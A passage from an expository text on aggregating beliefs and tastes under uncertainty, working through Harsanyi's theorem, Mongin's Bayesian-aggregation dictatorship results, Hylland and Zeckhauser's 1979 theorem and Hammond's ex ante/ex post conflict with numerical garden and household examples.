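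Weights of 0.6 for Ada and 0.4 for Ben don't mean that Ada counts for more, because doubling all her utilities would reduce her weight to 0.3 without changing any preference. The theorem also applies to one profile at a time, so the weights could be quite different if Ben's tastes changed. But a utilitarian rule must use the same weights whatever people's utilities are.

Coulhon and Mongin get such a rule by adding a condition that links profiles. If each member's utility for x in one profile equals their utility for y in another, the group's utility for x in the first profile must equal its utility for y in the second. The weights are then constant across profiles, and they are equal if the rule also treats everyone alike.

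### Savage's framework, without lotteries

The framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 has no roulette wheels. An act assigns an outcome directly to each state, so we can't make a new act by tossing a coin between two others. However, Savage's axioms imply that probabilities are *nonatomic*, meaning that any event with positive probability can be split into two parts that both have positive probability. The Soviet mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940 that if finitely many people have nonatomic probabilities and we list all their probabilities for each event, the set of these lists is convex.

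As a result, people who disagree about most events must still agree about some. Suppose the state is the amount of summer rain on a scale from 0 to 1. One forecaster thinks all amounts equally likely. Another thinks larger amounts more likely, and gives the range from x to y a probability of y² − x². The first gives any range of width 0.5 a probability of one half. As such a range slides from the bottom of the scale to the top, the second forecaster's probability for it rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and it is one half for the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Both can therefore use rainfall in that range as a fair coin. By Lyapunov's theorem, for any finite number of people and any probability, there is an event to which they all assign that probability.

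We can use such events to mix acts. To mix f and g equally, we divide the states into regions where f and g each give a single outcome. In every region, we find a part that contains half of the region's probability according to every member and the group. The new act follows f on these parts and g elsewhere, so everyone values it halfway between f and g. The points for acts therefore form a convex set, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026) treats both Savage's framework and Anscombe and Aumann's as settings for Harsanyi's theorem, and proves that if a group violates unanimity only slightly, its utility is close to a weighted sum.

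Lyapunov's theorem also helps prove a result about beliefs alone. Suppose that whenever every member thinks E at least as likely as F, the group does too. Mongin showed that if the probabilities are nonatomic, the group's probability must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities. The weights add up to 1 because the members and the group all give probability 1 to the set of all states. Minimum agreement holds automatically, since every member thinks that event more likely than an impossible one.

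Convexity is essential here. If the only events are a dry summer, a wet summer, either and neither, Ada and Ben disagree about whether dry is likelier than wet, so the committee could give a dry summer probability 0.99, outside the range from 0.4 to 0.8, without contradicting anything they agree on.

De Meyer and Mongin also use their theorem to derive subjective probability, with states in place of people. They take one person who satisfies Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and treat her utility for what an act gives in each state as a separate member's utility. If an act is at least as good as another in every state, she must find it at least as good overall, which is semi-strong Pareto in this setting. Her overall utility is therefore a weighted sum of her utilities in each state, with non-negative weights. These weights are her probabilities, and they add up to 1 because an act that gives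 the same lottery in every state must have the same utility as that lottery.

### From a weighted sum to one probability and one utility

The Pareto conditions alone do not make anyone a dictator. The weighted sum exists whatever the members believe, and a committee that gives weight 0.6 to Ada and 0.4 to Ben satisfies all four conditions. But its preferences follow a peculiar pattern if we separate its values by summer.

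| | Contribution if dry | Contribution if wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Vegetables | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Each contribution already includes the members' probabilities. The contribution for flowers in a dry summer is 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56. The committee prefers flowers if the summer is dry and vegetables if it is wet, although neither Ada's nor Ben's tastes depend on the weather. Ada thinks a dry summer is more likely than Ben does, so her tastes count for more in the dry column and his count for more in the wet one.

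The meadow mix gets the higher entry in each column, so its value is 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. A committee with a single utility for both summers would have to value it between 0.70 and 0.80, because the mix always yields either flowers or vegetables. So the committee with weights 0.6 and 0.4 doesn't have one probability and one utility, even though it values mixtures of acts correctly and respects unanimity. Mongin points out that any positive weights will do if a group's utility may vary with the state. If it may not, the weighted sum must equal the expected utility of a single probability and a single state-independent utility, and so far we know only that weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fail this condition.

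## Why does the weighted sum collapse onto one person?

To compare the weighted sum with a single probability and a single utility, we set everybody's utility for one outcome to 0. This changes nobody's preferences. Bare soil already has utility 0 for Ada and Ben, and we now give it utility 0 for the committee too. Take the act that gives outcome x in state s and bare soil in every other state. Member i values it at pᵢ(s)uᵢ(x), and a group that maximises SEU values it at p₀(s)u₀(x). The constant b is 0, because everyone values an act that always gives bare soil at 0. So the weighted sum becomes

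p₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + aₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x)

for every state s and every outcome x.

Each member's values pᵢ(s)uᵢ(x) fill a table with a row for each outcome and a column for each state. Every entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, as in a multiplication table, so all the rows are multiples of one another. We can call such a table a *product table*. By the equation, a weighted sum of the members' product tables must also be a product table, but such sums usually aren't. With weights of 0.6 for Ada and 0.4 for Ben, the committee's row for flowers was 0.56 and 0.24, and its row for vegetables was 0.40 and 0.30. The flowers row gives a probability of a dry summer of 0.56/0.80 = 0.7, while the vegetables row gives 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, so the rows aren't multiples of one another.

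Both figures are averages of Ada's 0.8 and Ben's 0.4, but with different weights. The committee values flowers at 0.8, and 0.6 of that comes from Ada, so her opinion about the weather gets three quarters of the weight in bets on flowers, which gives 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The committee values vegetables at 0.7, and only 0.3 of that comes from Ada, so her opinion gets three sevenths of the weight in bets on vegetables. In a weighted sum, the more people care about an outcome, the more their beliefs count in bets on it. Ada and Ben care about different outcomes, so the committee's apparent belief changes with the prize.

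Harsanyi's original theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes a common set of lotteries. Mongin and Pivato (2019) point out in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* that this amounts to giving everyone identical probabilities. If pᵢ(s) is the same for every person i, we can take it outside the sum, which leaves a product table whatever the weights.

### Members with independent tastes

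Suppose the members' utilities are affinely independent, so that no member's utility is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. If we add up the equation over all the states, each person's probabilities add up to 1, and we get

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x).

Replacing u₀(x) in the original equation with this sum and moving everything to one side gives

a₁(p₀(s) − p₁(s))u₁(x) + … + aₙ(p₀(s) − pₙ(s))uₙ(x) = 0.

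Now fix a state s and let x vary. We have a weighted sum of the members' utilities that is 0 for every outcome. If the number multiplying some member's utility were not 0, we could divide by it and write that utility as a weighted sum of the others', which affine independence rules out. So

aᵢ(p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)) = 0

for every member i and every state s.

Every member therefore either has weight 0 or has the group's probabilities. The weights cannot all be 0, because the group would then be indifferent between all acts. So at least one member is a probability dictator. If no two members have the same probabilities, only one member can have nonzero weight. The group's utility is then a multiple of that member's, and if the weight is positive, that member is an overall dictator.

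A group can combine the tastes of members who share a belief in any proportion. Suppose a committee has ten members with affinely independent utilities, of whom six give a dry summer probability 0.8, three give it 0.5 and one gives it 0.4. The committee can combine the tastes of the six or of the three, or it can adopt the preferences of the one. It cannot give weight to members with different probabilities, even if those probabilities differed by only 0.01.

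We can also see the conflict without using weights. A mixed packet gives vegetables with chance one half and bare soil otherwise. Ben values this packet and flowers for certain at 0.5 each, while Ada values the flowers at 1 and the packet at 0.25. The committee compares an act that gives flowers if the summer is dry and the packet if it is wet with a lottery that gives flowers with chance 0.8 and the packet otherwise. Ada is indifferent because she thinks a dry summer has probability 0.8. Ben is indifferent because he values the flowers and the packet equally. By Pareto indifference, the committee is indifferent too. So either it gives a dry summer probability 0.8, or it values flowers at half of what it values vegetables, as Ben does.

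Ada is indifferent between vegetables for certain and an even chance of flowers or bare soil, but Ben is not. The same reasoning, with a lottery chance of 0.4, shows that the committee must either give a dry summer probability 0.4, as Ben does, or value vegetables at half of what it values flowers, as Ada does. It can't hold both people's probabilities, and it can't have both people's tastes unless it values everything at 0. That leaves only Ada's probability with Ada's tastes, or Ben's probability with Ben's tastes.

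In larger groups, affine independence guarantees that for each member there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference, so we can repeat the argument for each member.

Ada and Ben were indifferent between the act and the lottery for unrelated reasons. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it *spurious unanimity* when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He observes that, roughly speaking, the impossibility theorem's assumptions ensure that the Pareto principle applies to at least one spurious case and at least one case of genuine agreement. The proof fails if the group may ignore the spurious cases.

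### Members with independent beliefs

Now suppose instead that the members' probabilities are linearly independent, so that no member's probability is a weighted sum of the others'. We need no assumption about their tastes. Choose an outcome z that the group does not value at 0, and divide the original equation for z by u₀(z). This gives

p₀(s) = c₁p₁(s) + … + cₙpₙ(s), where cᵢ = aᵢuᵢ(z)/u₀(z).

For a dry summer and flowers, these were the weights 0.75 and 0.25. Adding up over the states shows that the c's add up to 1. If we put this expression for p₀(s) back into the equation for any other outcome x, we get

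(c₁u₀(x) − a₁u₁(x))p₁(s) + … + (cₙu₀(x) − aₙuₙ(x))pₙ(s) = 0.

This time we fix x and let s vary. Since the probabilities are linearly independent, every bracket must be 0, so cᵢu₀(x) = aᵢuᵢ(x) for every member and every outcome.

The c's add up to 1, so at least one of them, cᵢ, is positive. The group's utility is aᵢ/cᵢ times member i's utility. Under semi-strong Pareto aᵢ cannot be negative, so member i is a utility dictator. Everyone with a non-zero weight also has a utility that is a multiple of the group's. If no two members have utilities that are multiples of each other, only one member has a non-zero weight, and the group must adopt that member's probabilities too.

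In the garden, some bets isolate Ada's tastes. Suppose one seed packet gives x with chance 0.4 if the summer is wet, and another gives x with chance 0.6 if it is dry. Both otherwise leave bare soil. Ben thinks each packet gives x with probability 0.24, so he is indifferent between them whatever x is. Ada thinks switching from the first to the second raises the probability of x from 0.08 to 0.48, so she gains 0.4 times her utility for x. The committee gains (p₀(dry) − 0.4) times its utility for x, and this must be proportional to Ada's gain. So either the committee shares Ben's probability of 0.4 for a dry summer, or its utility is a multiple of Ada's.

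Dick and Jane's disagreement about the dog shows that linearly independent beliefs settle little on their own. Dick gives E probability 0.1 and Jane gives it 0.3, yet the household that wanted the dog could give it 0.05, with c equal to 1.25 for Dick and −0.25 for Jane (1.25 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.05). Dick is then a utility dictator but not a probability dictator, and Jane is also an inverse utility dictator.

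### The determinant for two people

When Dick and Jane choose among three prizes, we can check every possible pair of weights at once. Both give the best prize utility 1 and the worst prize 0. Dick gives E probability 0.1 and the middle prize r utility 0.1, and Jane gives them 0.3 and 0.4. With weights of one half each, the group's table is as follows.

| | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
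| r | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| Best prize | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The entry for r if E happens, for example, is half of (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4), or 0.065. So r is worth 0.065/0.2 = 0.325 of the best prize if E happens, and 0.185/0.8, or about 0.231, if it doesn't. But a group with a single utility for all states must value r at the same fraction in both cases.

The *determinant* of a two-by-two table is the product of the entries on one diagonal minus the product of those on the other. It is 0 exactly when the rows are multiples of each other, or one of them is all zeros, which makes it a test for product tables. Here it is 0.065 × 0.8 − 0.185 × 0.2 = 0.015. In general, if Jane has weight a and Dick has weight 1 − a, the determinant is

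a(1 − a)(p₂ − p₁)(u₂ − u₁),

where p₁ and u₁ are Dick's probability of E and utility for r, and p₂ and u₂ are Jane's.

This formula follows from the row sums. The bottom row adds up to 1 and the top row adds up to the average of the two utilities, so the determinant simplifies to the average of the products p·u minus the product of the averages. The same difference made the averaged member fail in Dick and Jane's choice between F and G, where it was 0.06 × a(1 − a).

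The formula gives 0 only if a is 0 or 1, or if Dick and Jane agree about E, or if they agree about r. So if they disagree about both, one of them must have all the weight. Seidenfeld and his colleagues published this two-person theorem in 1989. For Ada and Ben, whose utilities have no common best prize, the corresponding product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.072. The factors are the two weights, the difference between their probabilities, and the determinant of their utilities for flowers and vegetables, 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5. The committee's table also gives 0.56 × 0.30 − 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.072.

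For larger groups, we use the *rank* of a table, which is the smallest number of product tables that add up to it. If the members' probabilities are linearly independent and their utilities are affinely independent, the rank of the group's table equals the number of members with non-zero weight. A group that maximises SEU has a table of rank 1, so exactly one member has non-zero weight. Without independence, several product tables can add up to a single product table, as they did when Sally joined Dick and Jane.

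### Mongin's theorems

Mongin proved the general result in Savage's framework in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (journal version 1995). He proved it again in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* (1998) in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, where the derivation is easier. In both, the members and the group maximise subjective expected utility with state-independent utility. In the table, "independent tastes" means affinely independent utilities and "independent beliefs" means linearly independent probabilities.

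| The group satisfies | Independent tastes | Independent beliefs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | A probability dictator | A utility dictator or an inverse one | An overall dictator or an inverse one |
| Semi-strong or weak Pareto | A probability dictator | A utility dictator | An overall dictator |
| Strong Pareto | All members and the group have the same probabilities | All members' utilities are multiples of one another, and one member is a utility dictator | Impossible with two or more members |

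Inverse dictators appear only in the top row because Pareto indifference allows negative weights.

Mongin proves that either kind of independence guarantees minimum agreement, meaning there is a pair of acts that everyone ranks strictly the same way. Weak Pareto therefore has the same consequences here as semi-strong Pareto.

Strong Pareto requires all the weights to be positive, which turns the dictatorship result into an impossibility result. When tastes are independent, everyone with nonzero weight shares the group's probabilities, so all members must share them. If even two members disagree about the chance of a dry summer, no group preference satisfies all the conditions. When beliefs are independent, everyone's utility must be a multiple of everyone else's, though some of the multiples may be negative, as in the household with the dog. If everyone also prefers the same lottery to the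 same alternative, the multiples are all positive and the members have the same tastes.

Savage's framework may have no smallest states over which to sum the equation. But an act that gives x whatever happens yields u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) directly, and an act that gives x if event E happens and bare soil otherwise yields the original equation with E in place of s. The rest of the algebra is the same.

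Starr in 1973 and Hammond in the early 1980s had already shown, in welfare economics, that respecting people's preferences between uncertain prospects can conflict with rational choice by society. According to Mongin and Pivato, Mongin's 1995 formulation sharpened the conflict by removing assumptions specific to that field. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, call it his most celebrated result on the subject.

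### How much disagreement the theorems require

The Pareto principle forces a dictatorship only when people's tastes differ as well as their beliefs. If everyone has the same utility, the group can average the members' beliefs however much they differ. Independent beliefs are enough to give the group some member's tastes, but tastes must also differ before the group is forced to adopt some member's beliefs. Economists often summarise these results by saying that the Pareto principle leads to dictatorship when beliefs differ, as *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) does, which is fair for the typical case but leaves out the role of tastes.

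Mongin concedes that the conditions are simple for two people but more technical and harder to interpret for three or more. They also limit the size of the group. Ten people's probabilities can be linearly independent only if there are at least ten states, and their utilities can be affinely independent only if there are at least eleven outcomes. A committee of ten that considers only dry and wet summers therefore cannot meet the condition on beliefs. But if its members' tastes are independent, it has an overall dictator whenever all ten assign different probabilities to a dry summer, because the proof for independent tastes requires only that their probabilities differ.

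Because the conditions are exact, a tiny difference in tastes can force a group to have a dictator. If Jane valued r at 0.1, as Dick does, their household could average their probabilities and respect every preference they share. If she valued it at 0.1001, the household would have to copy one of them completely. Nascimento shows that this jump disappears if the group may violate unanimity slightly. When the members' tastes are close, the group can adopt one member's tastes and any weighted average of their probabilities without ever going far against a preference they all share. This holds even when both beliefs and tastes are independent, so the group no longer needs a probability dictator, though one member's tastes still prevail.

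Suppose, for example, that Jane values r at 0.12, and the household adopts Dick's tastes and gives E the average probability, 0.2. The household's value for any act is then never above the equal-weight sum of Dick's and Jane's values, and at most 0.01 below it. So if both of them find one act at least as good as another, the household never values it more than 0.01 below the other, on a scale where the best prize is worth 1. With Jane's original utility of 0.4, the same calculation guarantees only that this gap is at most 0.15, which is thirty times the margin by which she and Dick both preferred F to G.

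## What did Hylland and Zeckhauser prove in 1979?

Hylland and Zeckhauser looked for a procedure that would combine any list of opinions, whereas the proofs so far start from one list and establish what the group's ranking must look like. The problem came from decision analysis, a set of techniques for writing down a decision maker's probabilities and utilities and choosing the act with the highest expected utility. In his 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis*, Howard Raiffa considered a decision maker who has no opinion of his own and relies on a panel of experts. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, gives a modified version of Raiffa's example, with two acts, x and y, and two states.

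| | Alice | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Utility of x in state 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Utility of x in state 2 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Utility of y in state 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Utility of y in state 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected utility of x | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Expected utility of y | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but their averaged utilities favour x in each state, so a group that uses those averages picks x whatever probability it gives to state 1. Changing the weights on the utilities doesn't help as long as the probability stays at 0.45. Alice's utilities favour y only if the probability of state 1 is below 0.25, and Bob's only if it is above 0.5. At 0.45 both favour x, and so does every weighted average of them.

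The example doesn't rule out every procedure, because a group can still make the right choice here by giving more weight to both Bob's probabilities and his utilities. If it gives them 80 per cent of the weight, its probability for state 1 is 0.6, and it values y at 5.56 and x at 5.28.

Zeckhauser set out a general argument in a 1968 discussion paper. Raiffa printed the theorem without a proof, and Seaver quotes it in *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making* (1976). The theorem is that for any procedure that combines probabilities and utilities separately and lets no single expert dictate both, "you can always concoct an example" in which the experts agree on one act and the procedure selects another. Michael Bacharach proved a similar theorem in 1975. Seaver, who was reviewing methods for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, thought that groups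 would go on making decisions regardless, so the useful test of a method was whether it did better than the available alternatives.

### The conditions and the conclusion

The 1979 article is about procedures that turn any list of probabilities and utilities into one probability p₀ and one utility u₀ for the group. Hylland and Zeckhauser impose the following conditions.

- *Separate aggregation*: p₀ depends only on the members' probabilities, and u₀ only on their utilities.
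- *Respect for unanimous beliefs*: if all members have the same probabilities, the group has them too.
- *Pareto optimality*: the group never picks an act if every member strictly prefers another available one. Applied to every pair of acts, this amounts to weak Pareto.

Hylland and Zeckhauser conclude that the procedure for beliefs must be dictatorial. The group's probabilities always match those of one member, d, whatever the others believe (p₀ = p_d for every list of probabilities). This member is a dictator in Arrow's sense, though only for beliefs.

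Aggregating probabilities and utilities separately follows the Bayesian principle that an individual should judge what is likely without regard to what is desirable. A garden committee might ask meteorologists about the summer and residents about the plants, and it shouldn't think a dry summer more likely because Ada has come to like flowers more. Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the 1979 conditions come from social choice theory and include a version of Arrow's independence condition, under which the group's ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how the members rank those two. The argument doesn't use Harsanyi's weighted sum.

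### Why separate aggregation creates a dictator

Dick and Jane's disagreement about the dog is enough to prove the theorem for two people. As before, Dick gives event E probability 0.1, Jane gives it 0.3, and they are considering a plan that brings a dog unless E happens. Suppose first that both want the dog. Dick thinks the plan has a 0.9 chance of bringing one, and Jane thinks 0.7. Both therefore prefer the plan to any lottery with less than a 0.7 chance of a dog, and prefer any lottery with more than a 0.9 chance to the plan. The household must have the same preferences, so it gives E a probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

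Now suppose Dick wants the dog and Jane doesn't. By the earlier argument, the household must give E a probability of at most 0.1 if it wants the dog, and at least 0.3 if it doesn't. Under separate aggregation, a change in tastes can't change the household's probability, so it must still lie between 0.1 and 0.3. It is therefore exactly 0.1 if the household sides with Dick, and exactly 0.3 if it sides with Jane.

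Beliefs can't affect whose side the household takes, either. If it sides with Dick, then by the same reasoning it adopts his probability for every event. So whoever gets their way when they disagree about the dog also determines what the household believes, even when they both want a dog.

If Dick and Jane both want the dog and both give E probability 0.3, the range from the first step shrinks to 0.3. Weak Pareto therefore makes the household respect unanimous beliefs in this case, and separate aggregation extends this to every other combination of tastes. The condition on unanimous beliefs is thus redundant in a framework with lotteries, but it still restricts how a group can form its beliefs. The group can't always give E probability 0.5, and it can't go above 0.7 when its members have each reached 0.7 from separate evidence.

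In the original theorem, every procedure that satisfies the conditions has a dictator for beliefs. If strong Pareto replaces weak Pareto, no procedure satisfies the conditions, even with such a dictator. For example, a household that always uses Dick's probabilities violates strong Pareto because, when he and Jane both want the dog, it is indifferent whenever he is indifferent, even if Jane has a strict preference.

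Raiffa's wording implies a dictator for both probabilities and utilities, while the 1979 conclusion is only about beliefs. A group can have a dictator for beliefs but not for utilities if a member may be indifferent to everything. Suppose the household sides with Dick whenever he and Jane disagree about the dog, but once he doesn't care and she wants one. He then has no strict preferences, so weak Pareto doesn't constrain the household, which can combine Jane's wish for a dog with Dick's probabilities.

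### Larger groups

To extend the argument to larger groups, we can divide the members into two camps, one in which everyone has Dick's views and one in which everyone has Jane's. Weak Pareto then requires the same thing as it does for Dick and Jane alone. The group's probabilities must therefore be those of one camp, and it is the same camp whatever the two camps believe.

This holds for every way of dividing the group, but it doesn't yet identify a single dictator, because the larger camp might always win. That can happen in a very simple setting. Suppose Dick, Jane and Sally give E probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. They decide by majority whether they want a dog, and adopt the middle opinion about E, 0.3. This procedure aggregates probabilities and utilities separately, has no dictator and satisfies weak Pareto.

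To check weak Pareto, suppose all three prefer act f to act g. The amount by which f raises the chance of a dog, compared with g, is a linear function of the probability of E, so it can't be positive for the two outer opinions and negative for the middle one, or the reverse. If one member disagrees with the other two about the dog, that member must also disagree with them about whether f makes a dog more likely, and so can't hold the middle opinion. The middle opinion therefore always belongs to someone who shares the group's taste, and the group prefers f because that member does.

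The procedure fails in more complex settings. With three states, for example, three members might each give probability 0.6 to a different state and 0.2 to the other two. The middle opinion about every state is then 0.2, so the probabilities add up to 0.6 instead of 1. With four or more outcomes, no procedure of this kind works. The shortest proof uses the weighted sum.

### A shorter proof

Choose one list of affinely independent utilities and keep it fixed. By separate aggregation, the group's utility u₀ is then the same whatever the members believe. Independent tastes guarantee that everyone strictly prefers some act to some other. So for any beliefs, weak Pareto makes the group's value for an act a weighted sum of the members' values, with no negative weights. For an act that gives outcome x in every state, this means

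u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

This equation contains no probabilities, and only one list of weights satisfies it because the utilities are affinely independent. The weights therefore depend only on the utilities.

At least one member, d, has a positive weight a_d, since otherwise the group would be indifferent between all outcomes. The last section showed that a_d(p₀(s) − p_d(s)) = 0 for every state s, so p₀ = p_d. The weight a_d doesn't change with the members' beliefs, so the group's probabilities equal d's for every list of beliefs. Since p₀ doesn't depend on tastes, this remains true when tastes change.

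If the committee in the garden example gives weights of 0.6 to Ada's utilities and 0.4 to Ben's, its probabilities must match both members' probabilities, which is impossible if they differ. The committee can avoid this only by adopting Ada's or Ben's own utilities, so when their tastes are affinely independent, the belief dictator is also the utility dictator.

This proof needs more outcomes than members, but if we group the members into blocks, four outcomes are enough for a group of any size. Suppose we divide a committee of ten into three blocks of identical members and give the blocks affinely independent utilities. The proof then applies with each block as one person, so the group adopts one block's probabilities whatever the blocks believe. Next we split that block in two and put everyone else into a third block. The group can't always adopt the third block's probabilities, because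 it rejects them when the other two blocks share a different opinion, so it must adopt those of one of the two parts. By repeating this step we reach a single member, d, whose probabilities the group adopts whenever the other nine agree with one another.

The nine might also have nine different opinions. We can give them all the same taste, and give d a different one that isn't a reversed copy of theirs. The group's utility is then d's, because it is d's for the same tastes when the nine share one opinion, and utilities can't depend on beliefs. So the weights of the nine add up to 0. No weight is negative, so each of them is 0, and the group adopts d's probabilities in this case as well.

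### One procedure or one profile

The 1979 theorem shows that every non-dictatorial procedure that aggregates probabilities and utilities separately fails for some profile, though it may work well for others. In the compromise between Dick, Jane and Sally, the group gave E probability 0.34 and valued the middle prize r at 0.34. This satisfied strong Pareto when Sally valued r at 0.3. If she came to value r at 0.6, only the three members' own views would satisfy weak Pareto. A group that aggregates separately must still give E probability 0.34, because no one's probabilities have changed, so it would violate weak Pareto.

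A committee whose members have the same tastes might object that the theorem doesn't matter to them. They can average their probabilities without ever overriding a shared preference, and the procedure fails only for tastes that none of them has. Samuelson similarly objected that welfare economics needs a ranking only for the actual profile.

The two-person theorem of Seidenfeld and his colleagues and Mongin's 1995 theorems can't be dismissed in this way, because they don't assume separate aggregation. They show that for nearly any single profile with enough disagreement about both facts and values, no compromise exists, even if the group chooses its probability and utility together, case by case.

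However, these theorems don't imply that the same person prevails in every profile. If the garden committee always adopts the whole ranking of whoever thinks a dry summer more likely, it satisfies weak Pareto in every profile, and neither Ada nor Ben is a permanent dictator. But it violates separate aggregation, because its taste in plants changes when its members revise their opinions about the weather. Metschl says the 1989 and 1995 theorems imply a dictator whose probability or utility the group follows whatever the others think. That is too strong for a single-profile result, but it is true if separate aggregation is also required.

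### Hammond's theorem

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites the 1979 article first among the works establishing that weighted sums of utilities satisfy the Pareto principle only if everybody has the same probabilities. That conclusion is closer to a theorem the economist Peter Hammond published in 1981. In Mongin's *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019), Hammond says he learned of the problem from James Mirrlees, who credited the idea to Peter Diamond. In a footnote to a 1967 article on the stock market, Diamond had distinguished two ways of judging an economy under uncertainty. Ross Starr had also asked, in 1973, when markets could still reach an efficient result if people's probabilities differed.

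The *ex ante* approach applies the Pareto principle to acts, before anyone knows the state, and so respects people's own probabilities. The *ex post* approach applies it only to the outcomes in each state. A social observer then maximises expected utility using a single probability distribution over the states. Hammond proved that the two approaches conflict unless people have the same probabilities.

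Suppose Ada and Ben now have separate plots, each of which produces ten kilograms of vegetables in any weather. Someone offers Ada one extra gram if the summer is dry in return for four grams if it is wet. She gives a dry summer probability 0.8, and 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4, so she is indifferent to such a small trade. Ben doesn't care about her harvest, so by Pareto indifference the observer must be indifferent too. Everything else is the same in both summers, so the observer values a gram for Ada equally in both and must also give a dry summer probability 0.8.

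Ben, who gives a dry summer probability 0.4, is indifferent to gaining three grams if it is dry and losing two if it is wet. By the same reasoning, the observer must give a dry summer probability 0.4, but no observer can give it both this probability and the earlier one.

An observer could avoid the problem by ignoring Ben's harvest, which would make Ada a dictator. Hammond rules this out by assuming that the observer counts every person's consumption as a gain, so the result is an impossibility, as in the strong Pareto results. According to Mongin and Pivato, Hammond's theorem and Starr's earlier work rely on assumptions from microeconomics, namely that outcomes are bundles of goods and that utilities are differentiable and rise with a person's own consumption. Private goods serve the same purpose as affinely independent utilities, since they allow changes that matter to only one person.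 Mongin's 1995 theorems don't need private goods, so they also apply to a shared garden bed.

Hammond's observer doesn't need a procedure, and the observer's probability can come from any source. The argument for Ada and Ben uses only one profile and doesn't require probabilities and utilities to be aggregated separately.

Mongin and Pivato also explain why the ex ante Pareto principle implies the ex post one. An act that gives the same outcome in every state is still an act, so an observer who respects unanimous preferences between all acts also respects unanimous preferences between outcomes. The conflict is between maximising the observer's own expected utility and respecting shared preferences between acts whose results depend on the state.

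Hammond preferred the ex post approach. He told Mongin that it could still use people's subjective probabilities by combining them directly in a separate procedure. An observer who does this can meet Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions of separate aggregation and respect for unanimous beliefs without a dictator, but will sometimes override a preference that everyone shares. An observer who averages probabilities and utilities would choose x for Alice and Bob, although both prefer y.

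## When can a group avoid the collapse and still maximise expected utility?

A group that has one probability and one utility and also respects every shared preference needs members who differ in the right way. To state the condition exactly, suppose that all the members prefer one particular outcome to another, as Dick and Jane do with their best and worst prizes, and set everyone's utilities for the two at 1 and 0. Under semi-strong Pareto, the group's value for any act is then a weighted average of the members' values, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. Bets on the better outcome show that the group's probabilities are the same weighted average of the members' probabilities. Acts that give one outcome in every state show that its utilities are the same weighted average of their utilities. An act that gives outcome x in state s alone then requires

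w₁p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(s)uₙ(x) = p₀(s) · u₀(x)

for every state and every outcome. The left side is an average of products and the right side is a product of averages. Statisticians call the difference between the two a covariance, so the condition is that beliefs and tastes are uncorrelated across the members, with each member counted according to their weight.

A dictatorship meets this condition trivially, because only one person's opinions count. Any weights meet it if all the members have the same probabilities, as in Harsanyi's case, or the same tastes. Some groups whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes also meet it.

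### Four people whose beliefs and tastes are unrelated

Suppose Tom and Mary join Dick and Jane. Tom gives event E the same probability as Dick does and likes the middle prize r as much as Jane does. Mary shares Jane's probability for E and likes r as much as Dick does. The last two columns give their values for the acts F and G from Dick and Jane's original choice.

| | Probability of E | Utility of r | Product | Value of F | Value of G |
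|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.131 | 0.126 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.077 | 0.102 |
| Mary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.059 | 0.084 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

For Dick and Jane alone, the average of the products was 0.065. Here it is 0.05, which equals 0.2 × 0.25. So a group that gives E probability 0.2 and r utility 0.25 values every act at the average of its members' values, and it satisfies strong Pareto, as the compromise with Sally did.

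This group has the same probabilities and utilities as the averaged member who wrongly preferred G to F when the group was only Dick and Jane. It still prefers G, but this no longer overrides a unanimous preference, because Tom and Mary also prefer G.

The four can also reach any other point in the box between Dick's and Jane's corners. Suppose they want a probability of 0.25, which is three quarters of the way from 0.1 to 0.3, and a utility of 0.2, which is one third of the way from 0.1 to 0.4. Jane holds the higher number on both, so she gets weight 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. Similarly, Mary gets 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, Tom gets 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12 and Dick gets 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The weighted average of their products of probability and utility is then 0.05, which equals 0.25 × 0.2.

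This method works with any number of states and outcomes. If, for every belief and every taste in the group, some member holds both, the group can choose weights for the beliefs and the tastes separately. Each member's weight is then the product of the weights on their belief and their taste.

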